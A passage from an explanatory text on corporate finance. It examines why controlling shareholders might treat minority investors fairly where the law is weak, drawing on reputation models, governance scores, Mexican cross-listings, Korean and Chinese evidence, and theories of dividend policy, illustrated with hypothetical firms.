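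Some investors may come back out of optimism alone. Shleifer and Vishny describe people who buy shares expecting the price to rise soon and give little thought to how the company will pay them. Investors with almost no protection financed most of the world's railway booms, and Shleifer and Vishny think investors with similar hopes may have supplied part of the share capital raised in East Asia's fast-growing economies. Such optimism can explain why a company gets money, but it gives the controller no new reason to treat investors well, and it weakens the one he already has, which is his need for more outside money. If hopeful newcomers would fund Norvale again three years after a theft, the Brandts would lose only about 24 by taking their 60.

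## Can a reputation for fairness last when the dealing will end?

In the previous section, nobody would pay for Norvale's last kiln because everybody was sure the family would take the money afterwards. Now suppose investors are unsure, because some founders would never take it and outsiders can't tell them from the ones who would. Gomes (2000), in *Going Public without Governance*, showed that this doubt can make even a dishonest controller behave well for a while, even though everyone knows when the dealing will end.

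In his model, a founder owns a whole company and is risk-averse, so she would accept a lower average income for a steadier one. She wants to sell shares so that less of her wealth depends on one business. The model runs for a fixed number of periods. In each one, she can sell shares before the company earns an uncertain cash flow. An honest founder shares all of that cash with the other owners, while the other kind can divert a fraction b, the most she can get away with under the law.

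Gomes assumes that investors can see whether a founder has diverted money but cannot prove it in court. He also assumes that nobody can write a contract that binds her for several periods. With either kind of enforcement, she could make a binding promise not to divert money, and investors would not need to rely on her reputation.

### A quarry with two years left

Anna Brandt, a cousin of the Norvale family, owns all of a quarry that has two years of stone left and should earn 100 a year on average. The law is weak enough that she could divert 30 a year (b = 0.3), at no cost except what she loses on her own shares. She can sell shares at the start of each year. They carry no votes, so she keeps control even if she sells them all. The risk of owning the whole quarry is as bad for her as losing 25 a year. This burden rises with the square of her stake, so the risk of a 60% stake is as bad as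 losing 9 a year.

If investors know that Anna is honest, they pay 200 for the quarry, and she sells all of it at once. If they know that she diverts, they expect only 70 a year and pay 140. She will take 30 a year whether she keeps 90% of the shares or none, so keeping some would expose her to risk without raising the price of the rest. She therefore sells everything at once and then takes 30 each year. She ends up with 200, as an honest founder would, because buyers have already subtracted what she will take.

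Suppose investors think there is a two-in-three chance that Anna is honest. If she is not, she will take 30 in the second year whatever happened in the first, because there is no later sale that taking the money could hurt. Investors therefore value the second year's profit at 90. But if they see her take money in the first year, they know she is dishonest and value the second year's profit at 70.

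Suppose she keeps a stake of α through the first year and plans to sell it at the start of the second. Taking 30 in the first year gains her 30(1 − α), since part of the money was already hers. It then costs her 20α when she sells. She holds back if

30(1 − α) ≤ 20α

which requires a stake of at least 60%. So she sells 40% at the start, treats the new shareholders fairly for a year, sells the other 60%, and then takes her 30. Investors foresee this and pay for the first 40% at a rate of 190 for the whole quarry (100 for the first year's profit and 90 for the second's).

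| What Anna gets | If she diverts | If she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of 40% at the start | 76 | 76 |
| Her 60% of the first year's profit | 60 | 60 |
| Sale of the other 60% | 54 | 54 |
| Money taken in the second year | 30 | 0 |
| Cost of risk | −9 | −9 |
| Total | 211 | 181 |

A diverting founder gets 211 this way, compared with 200 if she sells out at once and investors see through her. They would see through her, because selling out at once for 140 is a bad deal for an honest founder, who can get 181 by waiting. (The example assumes that investors read any other departure from the 40–60 pattern in the same way.)

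Investors break even on average. The founder who diverts gains at the expense of the honest founder, who gets 190, before the cost of risk, for a quarry worth 200. The honest founder still prefers this to keeping the whole quarry, which would be worth only 150 to her after the cost of bearing two years of risk.

Restraint in the quarry example raises the opening price from 180 to 190, less than 6%. In Gomes's model, this effect raises share prices significantly and makes founders more likely to take their companies public.

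### What the restraint depends on

Anna needs investors to trust her a fair amount from the start. If they thought the chance of honesty was only one in four, she would have to keep 80% of the shares through the first year to have enough to lose. The risk would cost her 16 and the reputation would bring in only 7.5, so a diverting founder would do better to sell out immediately.

Trust can also grow while a founder's record stays clean. Suppose investors start out thinking that half of founders are honest and half will divert money, and that half of the diverters do so in the first year. Of every four founders, two are honest and one is a diverter who has not yet taken money, so a founder with a clean record has a two in three chance of being honest. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, worked out this kind of reasoning in 1982. One application was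 to a monopolist who fights early competitors to scare off later ones.

Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2025), in *Firm reputation and agency*, study reputation in companies whose customers learn a product's quality only after buying it. When customers cannot see how the owner controls the managers, a good reputation can survive if customers start with enough trust and the company will operate for long enough. Visible safeguards can make things worse. If the owner knows whether the company is trustworthy, customers may take a costly safeguard as a sign that it is not, which gives the owner a reason to avoid the safeguard. A founder selling shares might face a similar problem if she hired an unusually strict auditor.

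As with Norvale, the restraint weakens if investors might not notice a theft. If they have only a 50% chance of noticing, Anna would need to keep 75% of the shares through the first year instead of 60%.

Shares without votes help protect investors in this model, even though the East Asian evidence shows that a gap between votes and stake lowers a company's value. In an earlier version, *Going Public with Asymmetric Information, Agency Costs and Dynamic Trading* (1997), Gomes explains that the reputation effect is stronger when managers can sell more shares without losing control. If Anna had to keep 51% of the shares to stay in charge, a low price at the second sale would lose her money only on the shares above 51%. She would then have to hold about 80% through the first year. The two findings are compatible, because extra votes protect investors in Gomes's model only while the controller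 still has shares to sell, and the Asian families may not have planned to sell any.

Gomes also finds that insiders sell more slowly when the moral hazard is worse, which roughly means that they have more to gain at the other owners' expense. The quarry example is too simple to show this, because a higher b raises the gain from theft and the fall in price by the same proportion, so the required stake stays at 60%.

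### Growth adds nothing if the company can borrow

In Gomes's model, a company's need for money to grow does not help it build a reputation with shareholders as long as it can borrow. This result contradicts the common argument that a company with good prospects will treat its shareholders well because it will need more money from them.

Suppose Anna doesn't mind risk and means to keep her shares. Before the second year, the quarry can buy a crusher for 45 that would raise that year's average profit from 100 to 160. If it issues shares to pay for the crusher, buyers who still trust her expect 144 to reach the shareholders, so they want 31% of the company for their 45. After a theft, they would expect only 112 and want 40%. The theft therefore seems to leave her with a considerably smaller share of the company.

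But she can borrow the 45 instead. A bank that can seize the crusher cares about what the crusher is worth and whether the court will hand it over, so it offers the same loan whether or not she has robbed her shareholders. The share price may be very low after a theft, but that doesn't hurt a founder who sells no shares.

Borrowing is no substitute for selling shares when a founder wants to reduce her risk, because a loan leaves all the risk of the business with her and usually adds to it. In Gomes's model, therefore, the founder's wish to sell her own shares protects minority investors, and the company's need for capital does not. The repeated-dealing calculation in the previous section gave the opposite impression because it assumed that nobody would fund Norvale after a theft, not even banks that had lost nothing.

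The popular argument holds again if debt is limited or costly. If the bank will lend only 25 against the crusher, the other 20 has to come from shareholders, and theft again carries a penalty, though a smaller one. A company whose main assets are research or a brand has less for a bank to seize. Heavy borrowing also risks bankruptcy, which a risk-averse founder particularly dislikes.

Weak courts may matter more than any of these. A court that fails shareholders may also fail banks, and a bank that can't count on seizing the crusher has to judge the borrower's character. It may then treat theft from shareholders as a warning that its own money is at risk. This plausibly repairs the reputation argument for the very countries where the puzzle arises, but it goes beyond Gomes's result and depends largely on the controller's reputation with lenders.

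Borrowing can even fund expropriation. Liu and Tian (2012), in *Controlling shareholder, expropriations and firm's leverage decision*, studied private Chinese companies and found more excess debt in those whose controllers held a larger share of the votes than of the equity. The controllers used the money for tunneling rather than profitable projects.

Families that run business groups can also avoid selling shares at a bad price by using profits from their older companies. Masulis, Pham and colleagues (2013), in *Does Group Affiliation Facilitate Access to External Financing?*, examined 13,542 first share offerings in 44 countries between 1997 and 2007, 540 of them by companies in family groups. Those companies tended to be younger and riskier than independent ones, yet they sold a smaller proportion of new shares, and the proportion was smaller still when the parent company had more retained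 profit. Masulis and colleagues think support from the group helps young companies that could not have raised the money alone, and their evidence does not suggest that expropriation is the main purpose of such groups. But the support also means that the family needs less money from new shareholders, so it has less to lose by treating them badly.

### Shareholders with some power

In Gomes's model, minority investors can punish a founder only by paying less for her remaining shares. In two other explanations of why people buy shares, investors have more power. Like Gomes's model, both assume that a court cannot check where the cash went.

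*Outside Equity* (Myers 2000) models a company whose investors cannot stop managers from capturing the cash flow but have enforceable rights to the assets. If investors could close the company, sell its plant for 200 and earn 10% elsewhere, managers who wanted to keep it going would have to pay them about 20 a year and could keep the rest. The managers must also put in some of their own money. Each payment only has to be large enough to persuade investors to stay for one more period.

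Investors with this power could also abuse it, for example by threatening to close the company whenever profits were high. Myers's argument therefore works only if something limits their intervention, such as an agreement with the managers or the difficulty of getting many shareholders to act together. In a working-paper version, *Outside Equity Financing* (1998), he compares two ways of limiting it. Investors in a partnership commit the assets for a fixed time, while those in a corporation commit them indefinitely but can eject the managers whenever they like. Going public can make sense for both managers and investors because scattered shareholders find it harder to interfere.

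Fluck's model in *Optimal Financial Contracting* (1998) relies on shareholders' right to dismiss managers regardless of performance, without proving wrongdoing. A manager who pays them too little loses the job and everything he could have taken from it later. This works only if the shares have no expiry date, since a manager has no reason to fear dismissal by shareholders who will be gone next year. In the earlier version, *The Optimality of Debt versus Outside Equity* (1995), Fluck finds that investors will hold only shares with unlimited life. Fluck's mechanism requires that the dealing have no foreseeable end, whereas Gomes's founder can behave well despite a known end because investors are unsure about her.

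Gomes's model is more relevant to minority investors in a controlled company. The Brandts have 56% of Norvale's votes, so the other shareholders can't dismiss them or close the company. Myers and Fluck better explain why people buy shares in companies where the outside shareholders could together outvote the managers.

### Do controllers sell gradually?

Gomes's model implies that founders sell their shares in stages, but evidence that they do would support the model only modestly, because other theories imply the same thing. In *Ownership Dynamics and Asset Pricing with a Large Shareholder* (2006), DeMarzo and Urosevic study a large shareholder who wants to spread her risk but whose monitoring makes the company more valuable. Buyers know that she will monitor less as she sells more, so today's price depends on the sales they expect later. She sells at once if the moral hazard is weak enough,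 and otherwise can sell gradually, even when buyers have no doubts about her honesty.

Where the law is weak, many controllers hardly sell at all. Foley and Greenwood (2010), in *The Evolution of Corporate Ownership after IPO*, followed companies in 34 countries from 1995 to 2006. Newly listed companies had concentrated ownership everywhere, but the concentration was more likely to fall afterwards in countries with strong investor protection, where companies with growth opportunities issued new shares. Slower selling under weak law fits Gomes's prediction about moral hazard, but a controller who sells very slowly has little to lose from a lower share price next year.

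Donelli, Larrain and Urzúa (2013), in *Ownership Dynamics with Large Shareholders*, found something similar in 20 years of data from Chile. Controllers' stakes were high and on average stable. In a typical year, the stake fell by five percentage points or more in about 6% of companies and rose by that much in about 7%, which does not look like a steady sale. When controllers let new share issues dilute their stakes, the share price had usually risen beforehand and did poorly afterwards, which suggests that they chose times when the shares were expensive. In Gomes's model, by contrast, buyers take the founder's strategy into account and pay a fair price on average.

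In the United States, doubts about insiders seem to have little effect on managers' share sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, in *Managerial ownership dynamics and firm value*, found that large falls in ownership through insiders' sales depended on past share returns and how easily the shares traded, and were mostly unrelated to measures of how much more insiders knew than outsiders. Large falls in ownership also did not reduce Tobin's Q. But American investors can rely on the courts, so this is a weak test of a theory about countries where investors can't.

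Historical evidence gives more support to the idea that trust can replace law. Franks and Mayer (2017) describe how ownership spread among many shareholders in many countries from the early twentieth century, without formal systems of investor protection. Institutions that helped investors and companies trust each other were developing at the time. But this history doesn't show that founders behaved well because they had more shares to sell.

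### When Chinese controllers became able to sell

China offers a more direct test, because for years most controllers of listed companies could not sell their shares on the stock market. Liao, Liu and Wang (2014), in *China's secondary privatization*, report that these controllers held two-thirds of the shares on average but gained nothing when the share price rose. Any transfer of their shares needed official approval, and the transfer price followed the book value of the company's assets. Before the reform, 42.3% of the companies in the sample had lent money to their controllers, and 29.7% had made deals such as asset sales with them. In most of these companies the stake belonged to the state and not to the officials who ran them, so the officials had less to lose from such dealings than a private owner of two-thirds would.

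In 2005 the government began to make these shares tradable, and most companies had completed the change by the end of 2007. If the prospect of selling restrains controllers, expropriation should have fallen. Several results suggest that it did:

- In private companies whose controllers had excess votes, Liu and Tian found that excess debt fell and that investors reacted more favorably to news of deals with the controller.
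- *Principal–principal agency problems and stock price crash risk* reports that sudden collapses in share prices became less likely, especially in companies with a lot of tunneling before the reform.
- According to *Split Share Structure Reform, Corporate Governance, and the Foreign Share Discount Puzzle*, the discount that foreign investors applied to Chinese companies shrank, especially where the state held more of the shares.

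Liao and colleagues found mixed evidence on how controllers behaved in both state-owned and private companies. Output and profits rose quickly, most of all in the state-owned ones, but possibly because officials could now win promotion by raising the value of the state's shares. Regulators were also ordering controllers to repay loans from their companies in 2006, so the reform was not the only reason for them to take less. And a controller who can sell his shares benefits from a higher price even if investors already know exactly what kind of person he is.

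## Do firms that need outside money treat investors better?

The theories in the last two sections make different predictions. If investors refuse to fund a controller who has taken from them, a company that needs outside capital should treat its shareholders well. But Gomes's model implies that this need makes no difference if the company can easily borrow instead. Companies in the same country have the same courts but need very different amounts of money, so comparing them is one way to test these predictions.

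### Growth, finance and governance scores

Durnev and Kim (2005), in *To Steal or Not to Steal*, compared companies in 27 countries. Their main measure of how well companies treat investors came from Credit Lyonnais Securities Asia (CLSA), a brokerage that rated 494 large companies in 2000. Its analysts answered 57 yes-or-no questions about each company, on matters such as board independence and the protection of minority shareholders. Companies under the same law got very different scores. In Malaysia, the scores of 47 companies ranged from 19 to 73 out of 100.

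Durnev and Kim measured growth opportunities by how fast sales grew between 1998 and 2000. To estimate the need for outside money, they calculated how fast each company could have grown by keeping all its profits and letting its debt rise in step with its assets, and subtracted this from the actual growth of its assets. A company that earned 10% on its shareholders' money could have grown by about 11% a year this way, so if its assets grew by 25%, its need was 14 percentage points.

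The working-paper version, Durnev and Kim (2004), reports these effects for a difference of one standard deviation:

- Faster sales growth went with an overall score 4.9 points higher, which is 10% of the average.
- A greater need for outside money went with an overall score 2.1 points higher, or 4%.
- A larger cash-flow stake went with a score for investor protection, one of the six categories in the overall score, that was 12.7 points higher, or 21%.

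All three effects were larger where the law was weaker, though not every difference was statistically significant. Durnev and Kim measured the strength of each country's law by multiplying an index of shareholders' rights on paper by a rating of how well the country enforces its laws. The scores run from 3 for Mexico to 42 for Hong Kong and Chile.

The 10% figure for growth seems to describe a hypothetical country with a legal score of zero. By the published coefficients, the effect of growth on the overall score shrinks as the law improves, reaches zero at a legal score of about 27, and is negative in India, Singapore, Chile and Hong Kong. At the average legal score of 22, the same difference in growth would raise a company's score by less than 2%. The effect of needing outside money starts smaller but shrinks less, and would still add about 2.5%. The need for outside money also had a statistically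 clearer effect on investor protection than on the overall score.

The effect of the controller's stake also levels off. The coefficients imply that, in a country with laws of average strength, investor protection is best when the controller owns about a third of the company, a little below the point where valuations in East Asia stopped rising. Companies scored 8.6 points lower when the controller's share of the votes exceeded its share of the cash flow by at least ten percentage points. But Durnev and Kim had ownership data for only 173 of the companies with CLSA scores, and when they left out banks and other financial firms, they could no longer distinguish the effect of the extra votes from zero.

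### Why better prospects should help

Durnev and Kim's model has a single period, in which the controller decides how much of the company's money to invest and diverts the rest. Suppose Norvale has profitable projects that would cost 200 in all. The best would triple the money invested, the worst would only return it, and the others are spread evenly between. If diverting money wastes 40% of it, the Brandt family nets 60 from every 100 it takes. With a 30% stake, the family gets at least as much from investing 100 only if the project at least doubles the money. Half of the projects do, so if Norvale has 200 in cash, the family invests 100 and diverts the other 100.

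Now suppose Norvale's prospects improve. It has projects that would cost 400 in total, and the best would return five times the money. Three quarters of them would at least double the money, so the family invests 300. If Norvale also has 400 in cash, the family again diverts 100.

The family diverts the same amount in both cases because the projects that are good enough for the company but not for the family always cost 100. In general, the sum diverted is

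(1 − α − c)/α + e

where c is the fraction wasted in diverting and e is any cash the company has beyond what its profitable projects need. (Here, 0.3/0.3 gives one unit of 100.) The profitability of the projects does not appear in the formula. Better prospects reduce the *share* of the company's funds that the controller diverts, from a half to a quarter in this example, only because Durnev and Kim assume that a company with better projects has more money. An appendix to the 2004 version considers a controller who takes the money after the projects have paid off. There too, the sum taken stays the same as prospects improve, and the share falls because the company is worth more.

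Finding a good site for a kiln doesn't give a company more cash. The table shows what changes if Norvale has 400 in cash whatever its prospects. It also adds a country with weaker law, where diverting wastes only 10%, so the family invests only in projects that at least triple the money.

| Law | Cost of all profitable projects | Diverted if cash equals that cost | Diverted if cash is always 400 |
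|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 200 | 200 (100%) | 400 (100%) |
| Weaker | 400 | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| Stronger | 200 | 100 (50%) | 300 (75%) |
| Stronger | 400 | 100 (25%) | 100 (25%) |

With a fixed amount of cash, better prospects do protect the minority investors' money, because every extra 100 the family invests is 100 it doesn't take. This makes the argument for growth stronger than in the original model, but it removes the prediction that growth matters more where the law is weak. Better prospects now cut the diverted share by 50 points under both laws, whereas when cash rises with prospects, they cut it by 50 points under the weaker law and 25 under the stronger one. So the model explains the pattern in the scores only if companies with better projects also tend to have more money.

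Durnev and Kim summarise the argument that firms needing outside finance treat investors better with the saying that nobody spits into a well from which he plans to drink. Their model, however, does not depend on the controller needing money again in the future. She sells new shares to pay for a project and diverts some of the proceeds, which the buyers foresee. She wants to raise and divert as much as possible, but she loses control if she sells too much of the company. Suppose the finished project will be worth 500 and she can sell at most half of the company, which brings in 250. She can divert 150 if the project costs 100, but only 50 if it costs 200.

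The more money the controller needs to raise, therefore, the less she can take, even if she never has to raise money again. The new investors lose nothing, since they pay 250 for half of something worth 500. The earlier minority investors bear the loss, because their stakes shrink to make up for what she takes. The data do not show whether controllers who need a lot of money behave better for this reason or because they worry about the next share issue.

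### Which causes which?

Good treatment of investors might cause growth rather than result from it. A company that investors trust can raise money cheaply, build more plants and sell more.

Durnev and Kim hoped to avoid this problem by measuring financing need without using the amount of money a company raised. But their measure does use the growth of the company's assets, and a company can outgrow its own profits and usual borrowing only if someone provides more money. A company that badly wanted capital but could find none might therefore appear to need very little. Some of the link between need and good scores could exist because investors had already chosen the companies they trusted.

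Another possibility is that analysts simply admire fast-growing companies and give them good marks. Two results count against this:

- Durnev and Kim repeated the comparison with figures from the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which counted how many of 91 items of information each company disclosed. This requires little judgement, and fast-growing companies still did better. (Companies with a greater need for money also disclosed more, but the difference was not statistically clear.)
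- CLSA also scored companies on social matters such as child labor and the environment. Fast-growing companies did no better on these, and companies that needed money did slightly worse. Analysts who were dazzled by growth would probably have raised these marks too.

Companies in need of capital did better on the things that shareholders pay for, so the second result also suggests that they were not just run by nicer people.

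Durnev and Kim also estimated governance and valuation together, because each may influence the other. Companies with faster growth and those with more need for outside money still tended to have better overall governance scores. But this method requires a variable that affects valuation without affecting governance, and they had to assume that a company's industry was one. They advise caution about the result and acknowledge that a full answer would require tracking companies' governance over time.

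### Whether the scores measure conduct

A governance score describes a company's arrangements better than its behavior. Norvale could appoint independent directors, publish its accounts promptly and still overpay Brandt Haulage. Among the 208 companies that both CLSA and Standard & Poor's rated, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.20, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Larger companies disclosed more information but did worse on investor protection.

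Companies with more buildings and machinery had lower overall scores. Durnev and Kim suggest that such assets are harder to divert, so these companies can manage with weaker safeguards. If so, a high score may sometimes indicate that a company's assets are easier to divert, and its investors may be no safer than those in a low-scoring company with mostly fixed assets, such as a cement maker.

Investors seemed to value high scores. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher overall had a Tobin's Q about 9% higher on average, with a difference of 13.2% in Mexico and 4.6% in Hong Kong. That gives a controller who plans to sell shares a good reason to improve governance, especially where the law is weak. The direction of causation is again uncertain, because foreign investors may buy into highly valued companies and then press for better governance.

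Leora Klapper and Inessa Love also found that better-governed companies were worth more. In a study of the fall in share prices during the 2007–2009 crisis, Petrova and Stepanov cite Klapper and Love's 2004 paper and Durnev and Kim's as evidence that a company's own governance matters more for its value where the law is weak. However, both papers used the same CLSA scores, so any mistakes the analysts made in 2000 would affect both.

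### Mexican companies in New York

None of this shows whether investors punish a controller who has already taken from them. Jordan Siegel looked for evidence among Mexican companies that had also listed their shares in New York.

Benos and Weisbach (2004), in *Private Benefits and Cross-Listings in the United States*, explain that a controller who needs outside money may want to reassure investors by limiting his own ability to expropriate them, and can try to do so by listing in a country with stricter rules. Economists call this bonding. *What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (2017) describes a debate over whether a New York listing might work because American law can punish the controller or because the listing helps him build a reputation informally.

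The legal explanation depends on the law being enforced. Licht (2003) reports in *Cross-Listing and Corporate Governance* that Siegel searched the whole period since the American securities acts were passed and found almost no public enforcement against foreign companies, even when newspapers in their home countries had reported flagrant misconduct. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, confirmed this informally and said it was partly because the law is hard to enforce abroad.

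The rules for foreign companies were also looser, which left serious gaps for a minority investor worried about haulage contracts. An American company had to disclose its material dealings with its directors and controlling owners, but a foreign one had to do so only if it already disclosed them elsewhere. Foreign companies could easily get exemptions from the stock exchanges' rules on independent directors and audit committees.

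John Coffee, a law professor who had helped develop the bonding theory, replied that private investors did sometimes sue and that a threat can deter people even if they never see it carried out. Licht answered that Siegel had documented a long series of embezzlements at Mexican companies listed in the United States, so Mexican managers apparently knew they had little to fear.

Mexico's economic crisis put these controllers under strain. The government devalued the peso on December 20, 1994, after losing about two-thirds of its foreign currency reserves that year, according to Truman, a senior economist at the US Federal Reserve. In a slump, a controller has fewer good projects to lose if he cheats investors, and he may badly need cash for his other businesses. Investors therefore learn more from his honesty in a bad year than in a good one.

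In *Can foreign firms bond themselves effectively by renting US securities laws?*, Siegel (2005) found that some Mexican insiders took from their companies without legal punishment. Others, who had listed in New York and kept a clean record through the downturn, gained lasting access to outside finance. Siegel concluded that reputation explained the success of these listings better than the law did.

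This is better evidence for the reputation argument than governance scores are, because it concerns what controllers did and what happened to them afterwards. But a clean record may partly reflect a sound business, and investors could be rewarding the business. A company with strong exports might come through a crisis without its controller being tempted to take anything, and lenders would welcome it afterwards because it was sound. Weak companies might suffer more theft and also deserve less credit.

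Studies of governance after a foreign listing give mixed results. *The Impact of Cross-Listing on Corporate Governance* (2015) found that companies' governance became more like that of companies in the new market, and that this change was associated with a 1.5% higher company value. In Durnev and Kim's data, companies listed in the United States had better overall governance scores, but their scores for investor protection were not clearly better. A foreign listing may therefore change a company's boards and accounts more reliably than it stops the controlling owner from expropriating minority investors.

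Licht thinks companies list abroad mainly to raise money more cheaply and get more attention from investors, and accept stricter rules only if they must. Benos and Weisbach think there is compelling evidence that protecting shareholders is one of several motives. Both views hold that companies go abroad for capital, but they differ on whether seeking it makes a controller behave better. That depends on what investors demand in return.

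Mexican companies can also reassure outsiders by forming an alliance with a foreign multinational. In a 2009 study, Siegel examined when such an alliance does more than an American listing to ensure good governance. A multinational that supplies technology can watch its partner closely and end the alliance, while a shareholder in New York may know little about the company and can only sell. Similarly, Cole and Kehoe suggested in research on government debt that a government that defaults may lose more than its access to loans.

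The punishment can be unreliable, as one Mexican controller's later history shows. In the mid-2000s the SEC investigated the business practices of Ricardo Salinas Pliego, who controlled the broadcaster TV Azteca. According to Institutional Investor's *Escape from New York*, he called the investigation a witch-hunt and withdrew his companies' shares from New York. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I don't believe in US law being applicable to me. Period."

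TV Azteca could still raise money after a public fight with the American regulator and an exit from the American stock market. Snell & Wilmer's *Mexico's TV Azteca Files for Bankruptcy Amid Major Tax Settlement* (2026) reports that the company issued $400 million of unsecured notes in 2017 and later defaulted on them. Creditors were suing in New York when it filed for bankruptcy in Mexico. These lenders had no collateral, unlike the bank that would lend to Anna Brandt after a theft because it could seize her crusher. An investigation does not prove that a controller took anything, and companies default for many reasons, including a large tax bill in this case.

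### Korean controllers who can do without a high share price

Korea is an example of what can happen when a controller does not plan to sell his shares or need money from existing shareholders. In the CLSA scores for 2000, 24 Korean companies averaged 39 out of 100, and the best scored 53. Eight Mexican companies averaged 56, although Mexico had the weakest law in the sample. Yet Standard & Poor's found that Korean companies disclosed slightly more than average.

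Korean shares have long been cheap compared with the companies' assets and profits, which investors call the "Korea discount". In February 2024 the government started a program that encouraged listed companies to publish plans for raising their value. Critics of the family-run groups blame the discount on controllers who favor their other firms and pay small dividends. Others cite low profits, volatile industries, and the risk of conflict with North Korea. These explanations are compatible, and a low price alone does not show how much controllers take.

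The debate has drawn attention to inheritance tax as a reason for controllers to prefer a low share price. Korea taxes large inheritances at up to 50%, and a surcharge on the value of a controlling owner's shares can bring the effective rate to about 60%. Suppose a family's shares would be worth 300 if the company treated all investors fairly, but sell for 150 because investors expect it not to. At a 60% rate, the heirs owe 90 instead of 180. If they pay by selling shares, they have to sell 60% of them at either price, but if they can pay with other money, the low price saves them 90 and they keep control.

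Anna Brandt has a reason to be fair to investors, because she wants a good price for the rest of her quarry. A Korean heir who will never sell doesn't have that reason. Similarly, a better score might add 13.2% to a Mexican company's value, but that is of little use to an owner who doesn't want to sell shares or issue new ones.

Even a Korean company that has excellent prospects and needs a lot of money can raise it without asking its existing shareholders. In 2020 LG Chem moved its fast-growing battery business into a new subsidiary, LG Energy Solution. The subsidiary sold shares to the public in January 2022 and found plenty of buyers, raising more than $10 billion, even though many of LG Chem's shareholders felt badly treated. They had received no shares in the new company and owned part of the business only through LG Chem, though some had bought their LG Chem shares because of the batteries.

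The 2024 program was voluntary, so it worked best on controllers who already wanted a higher share price. In July 2025 Korea's parliament went further and amended the Commercial Act so that directors owe a duty of loyalty to shareholders as well as to the company. If the courts enforce it, the new duty will give even a family that never intends to sell a share a stronger reason not to expropriate minority investors.

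## Why do controllers pay dividends they could keep?

Critics of Korea's business groups object to small dividends as well as unfair deals, because the controller can still divert cash that a company keeps. A dividend pays the same amount on every share of a class, so the Brandts can't pay themselves one without also paying the other holders of that class.

If Norvale pays out 100 in spare cash, the Brandts receive 30 and the other shareholders 70. If the family instead diverted the cash through Brandt Haulage at a cost of 10, as before, it would keep 90, so the dividend costs it 60. In general, a controller with a stake of α gives up 1 − α − c for each unit the company pays out, where c is the fraction that diverting would waste. With an 80% stake, the family would give up only 10.

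### Cash that leaves the company

The Brandts could also leave the 100 in Norvale and promise not to touch it, but investors have good reason to prefer the dividend. In the earlier example of repeated dealing, investors' continued funding was worth 90 to the family, and the family could net only 60 from a theft. If Norvale saves 100 a year, after two years the family can take 200 and net 120, so it steals. If Norvale pays out the 100 every year, the family never has enough within reach to make theft worthwhile. Regular dividends therefore act as a commitment by limiting what the controller can take later.

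Without dividends, a company's cash can grow very large over time. NBER's *Why Do Firms Pay Dividends?* describes 25 large American companies that would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, or 51% of their assets, if they had never paid dividends. They actually held $160 billion.

*Dividend Policy with Controlling Shareholders* (Sáez Lacave and Gutiérrez Urtiaga, 2014) explains another reason to value dividends, which the American law professor Frank Easterbrook gave in 1984. A company that pays out its profits has to raise new money when it wants to invest, and the people who supply the money can examine the company first. Norvale could build a kiln with last year's profit without asking anyone, but if it has paid that profit out, a bank or a new shareholder may want to know why haulage costs so much. Raising money involves fees that Norvale would avoid by keeping its profit, but the scrutiny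 can be worth the expense. Dividends also stop a company from building up so much cash that its controller has little to fear from losing outside capital.

These arguments explain why investors want dividends, but the controller decides whether to pay them. Shareholders in a public company generally can't force it to pay, as Sáez Lacave and Gutiérrez Urtiaga point out, and courts rarely overturn a decision to keep the profits if the company offers a meaningful explanation. In Germany, Italy and Japan, the shareholders' meeting has to approve the dividend, but this doesn't help minority investors much when the controller has most of the votes.

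### Do dividends result from legal rights or replace them?

*Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2000) sets out two possible reasons why controllers pay dividends. In its "outcome model", they pay because minority shareholders can use their legal rights to press for cash. These shareholders may sue, vote for different directors or sell their shares to a hostile bidder. Voting achieves little against the Brandts' 56%, and the other shareholders can't threaten to take back the assets as investors can in Myers's model. But if better courts made it cost the family 75 instead of 10 to divert 100, the family would keep only 25 and would prefer the 30 it would receive as its share of a dividend.

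In the "substitute model", dividends make up for weak legal rights. A controller who wants to issue shares in the future pays dividends to earn a reputation for treating minority shareholders decently. Investors who know that a dividend costs the Brandts 60 may conclude that the family values their trust at more than 60. Where courts protect minority shareholders well, the family has less need for such a reputation.

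The models therefore make opposite predictions about countries with weak law. If dividends result from legal rights, companies there should pay less than companies elsewhere. If dividends replace legal rights, they should pay more, because their investors have more reason to fear expropriation.

The models also differ on fast-growing companies. In the outcome model, shareholders with strong legal protection may let a fast-growing company keep its profits because they expect their share of the proceeds later, so it should pay lower dividends than a slow-growing one. Where protection is weak, shareholders take whatever they can get, so growth should matter less. In the substitute model, a fast-growing company has the most to gain from a good reputation where protection is weak, because it will soon need to raise money, so it may pay higher dividends than a slow-growing one. This last prediction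 is less certain because a fast-growing company also has better uses for its cash.

### Payouts in 33 countries

La Porta and colleagues tested these predictions on about 4,000 companies in 33 countries. Companies paid higher dividends where the law protected minority shareholders better. In countries with strong protection, fast-growing companies paid lower dividends than slow-growing ones, while growth made little difference in countries with weak protection. La Porta and colleagues concluded that the outcome model fits better. The difference in dividends between countries with strong and weak protection is the more important result, because the substitute model allows growth to have almost any effect where protection is weak.

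Later work complicates the finding about growth. Sáez Lacave and Gutiérrez Urtiaga cite research by David Denis and Igor Osobov, who found that companies with poor growth opportunities were more likely to pay dividends in the United States, Canada and Britain, while those with good opportunities were more likely to pay in Germany, France and Japan. The pattern in the second group is closer to the substitute model, although none of those three countries has especially weak courts.

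Low dividends under weak law may also have causes other than controllers who keep the money for themselves:

- Lenders may want the cash to stay in the company. Byrne and O'Connor studied 22,374 companies in 35 countries and found that creditors' rights affected dividends more than shareholders' rights did. Where creditors had weak rights, they demanded lower dividends and companies agreed.
- Culture may matter more than law. Fidrmuc and Jacob (2008), in *A Cultural Explanation for the Agency Model of Dividends*, compared 6,982 companies in 41 countries. Dividends were higher in more individualistic societies and in those less willing to accept unequal power, and culture explained the differences better than the origin of a country's legal system did.

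A low national average can also hide some controllers who pay high dividends to build a good reputation. If a fifth of companies pay out 60% of their profits for this reason and the rest pay out 10%, the average is 20%, still below that of a country where every company pays out 40%. The comparison across countries is good evidence that reputation does not generally make up for weak law, but it does not rule out that some controllers pay dividends to win trust.

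### Investors have to see the danger

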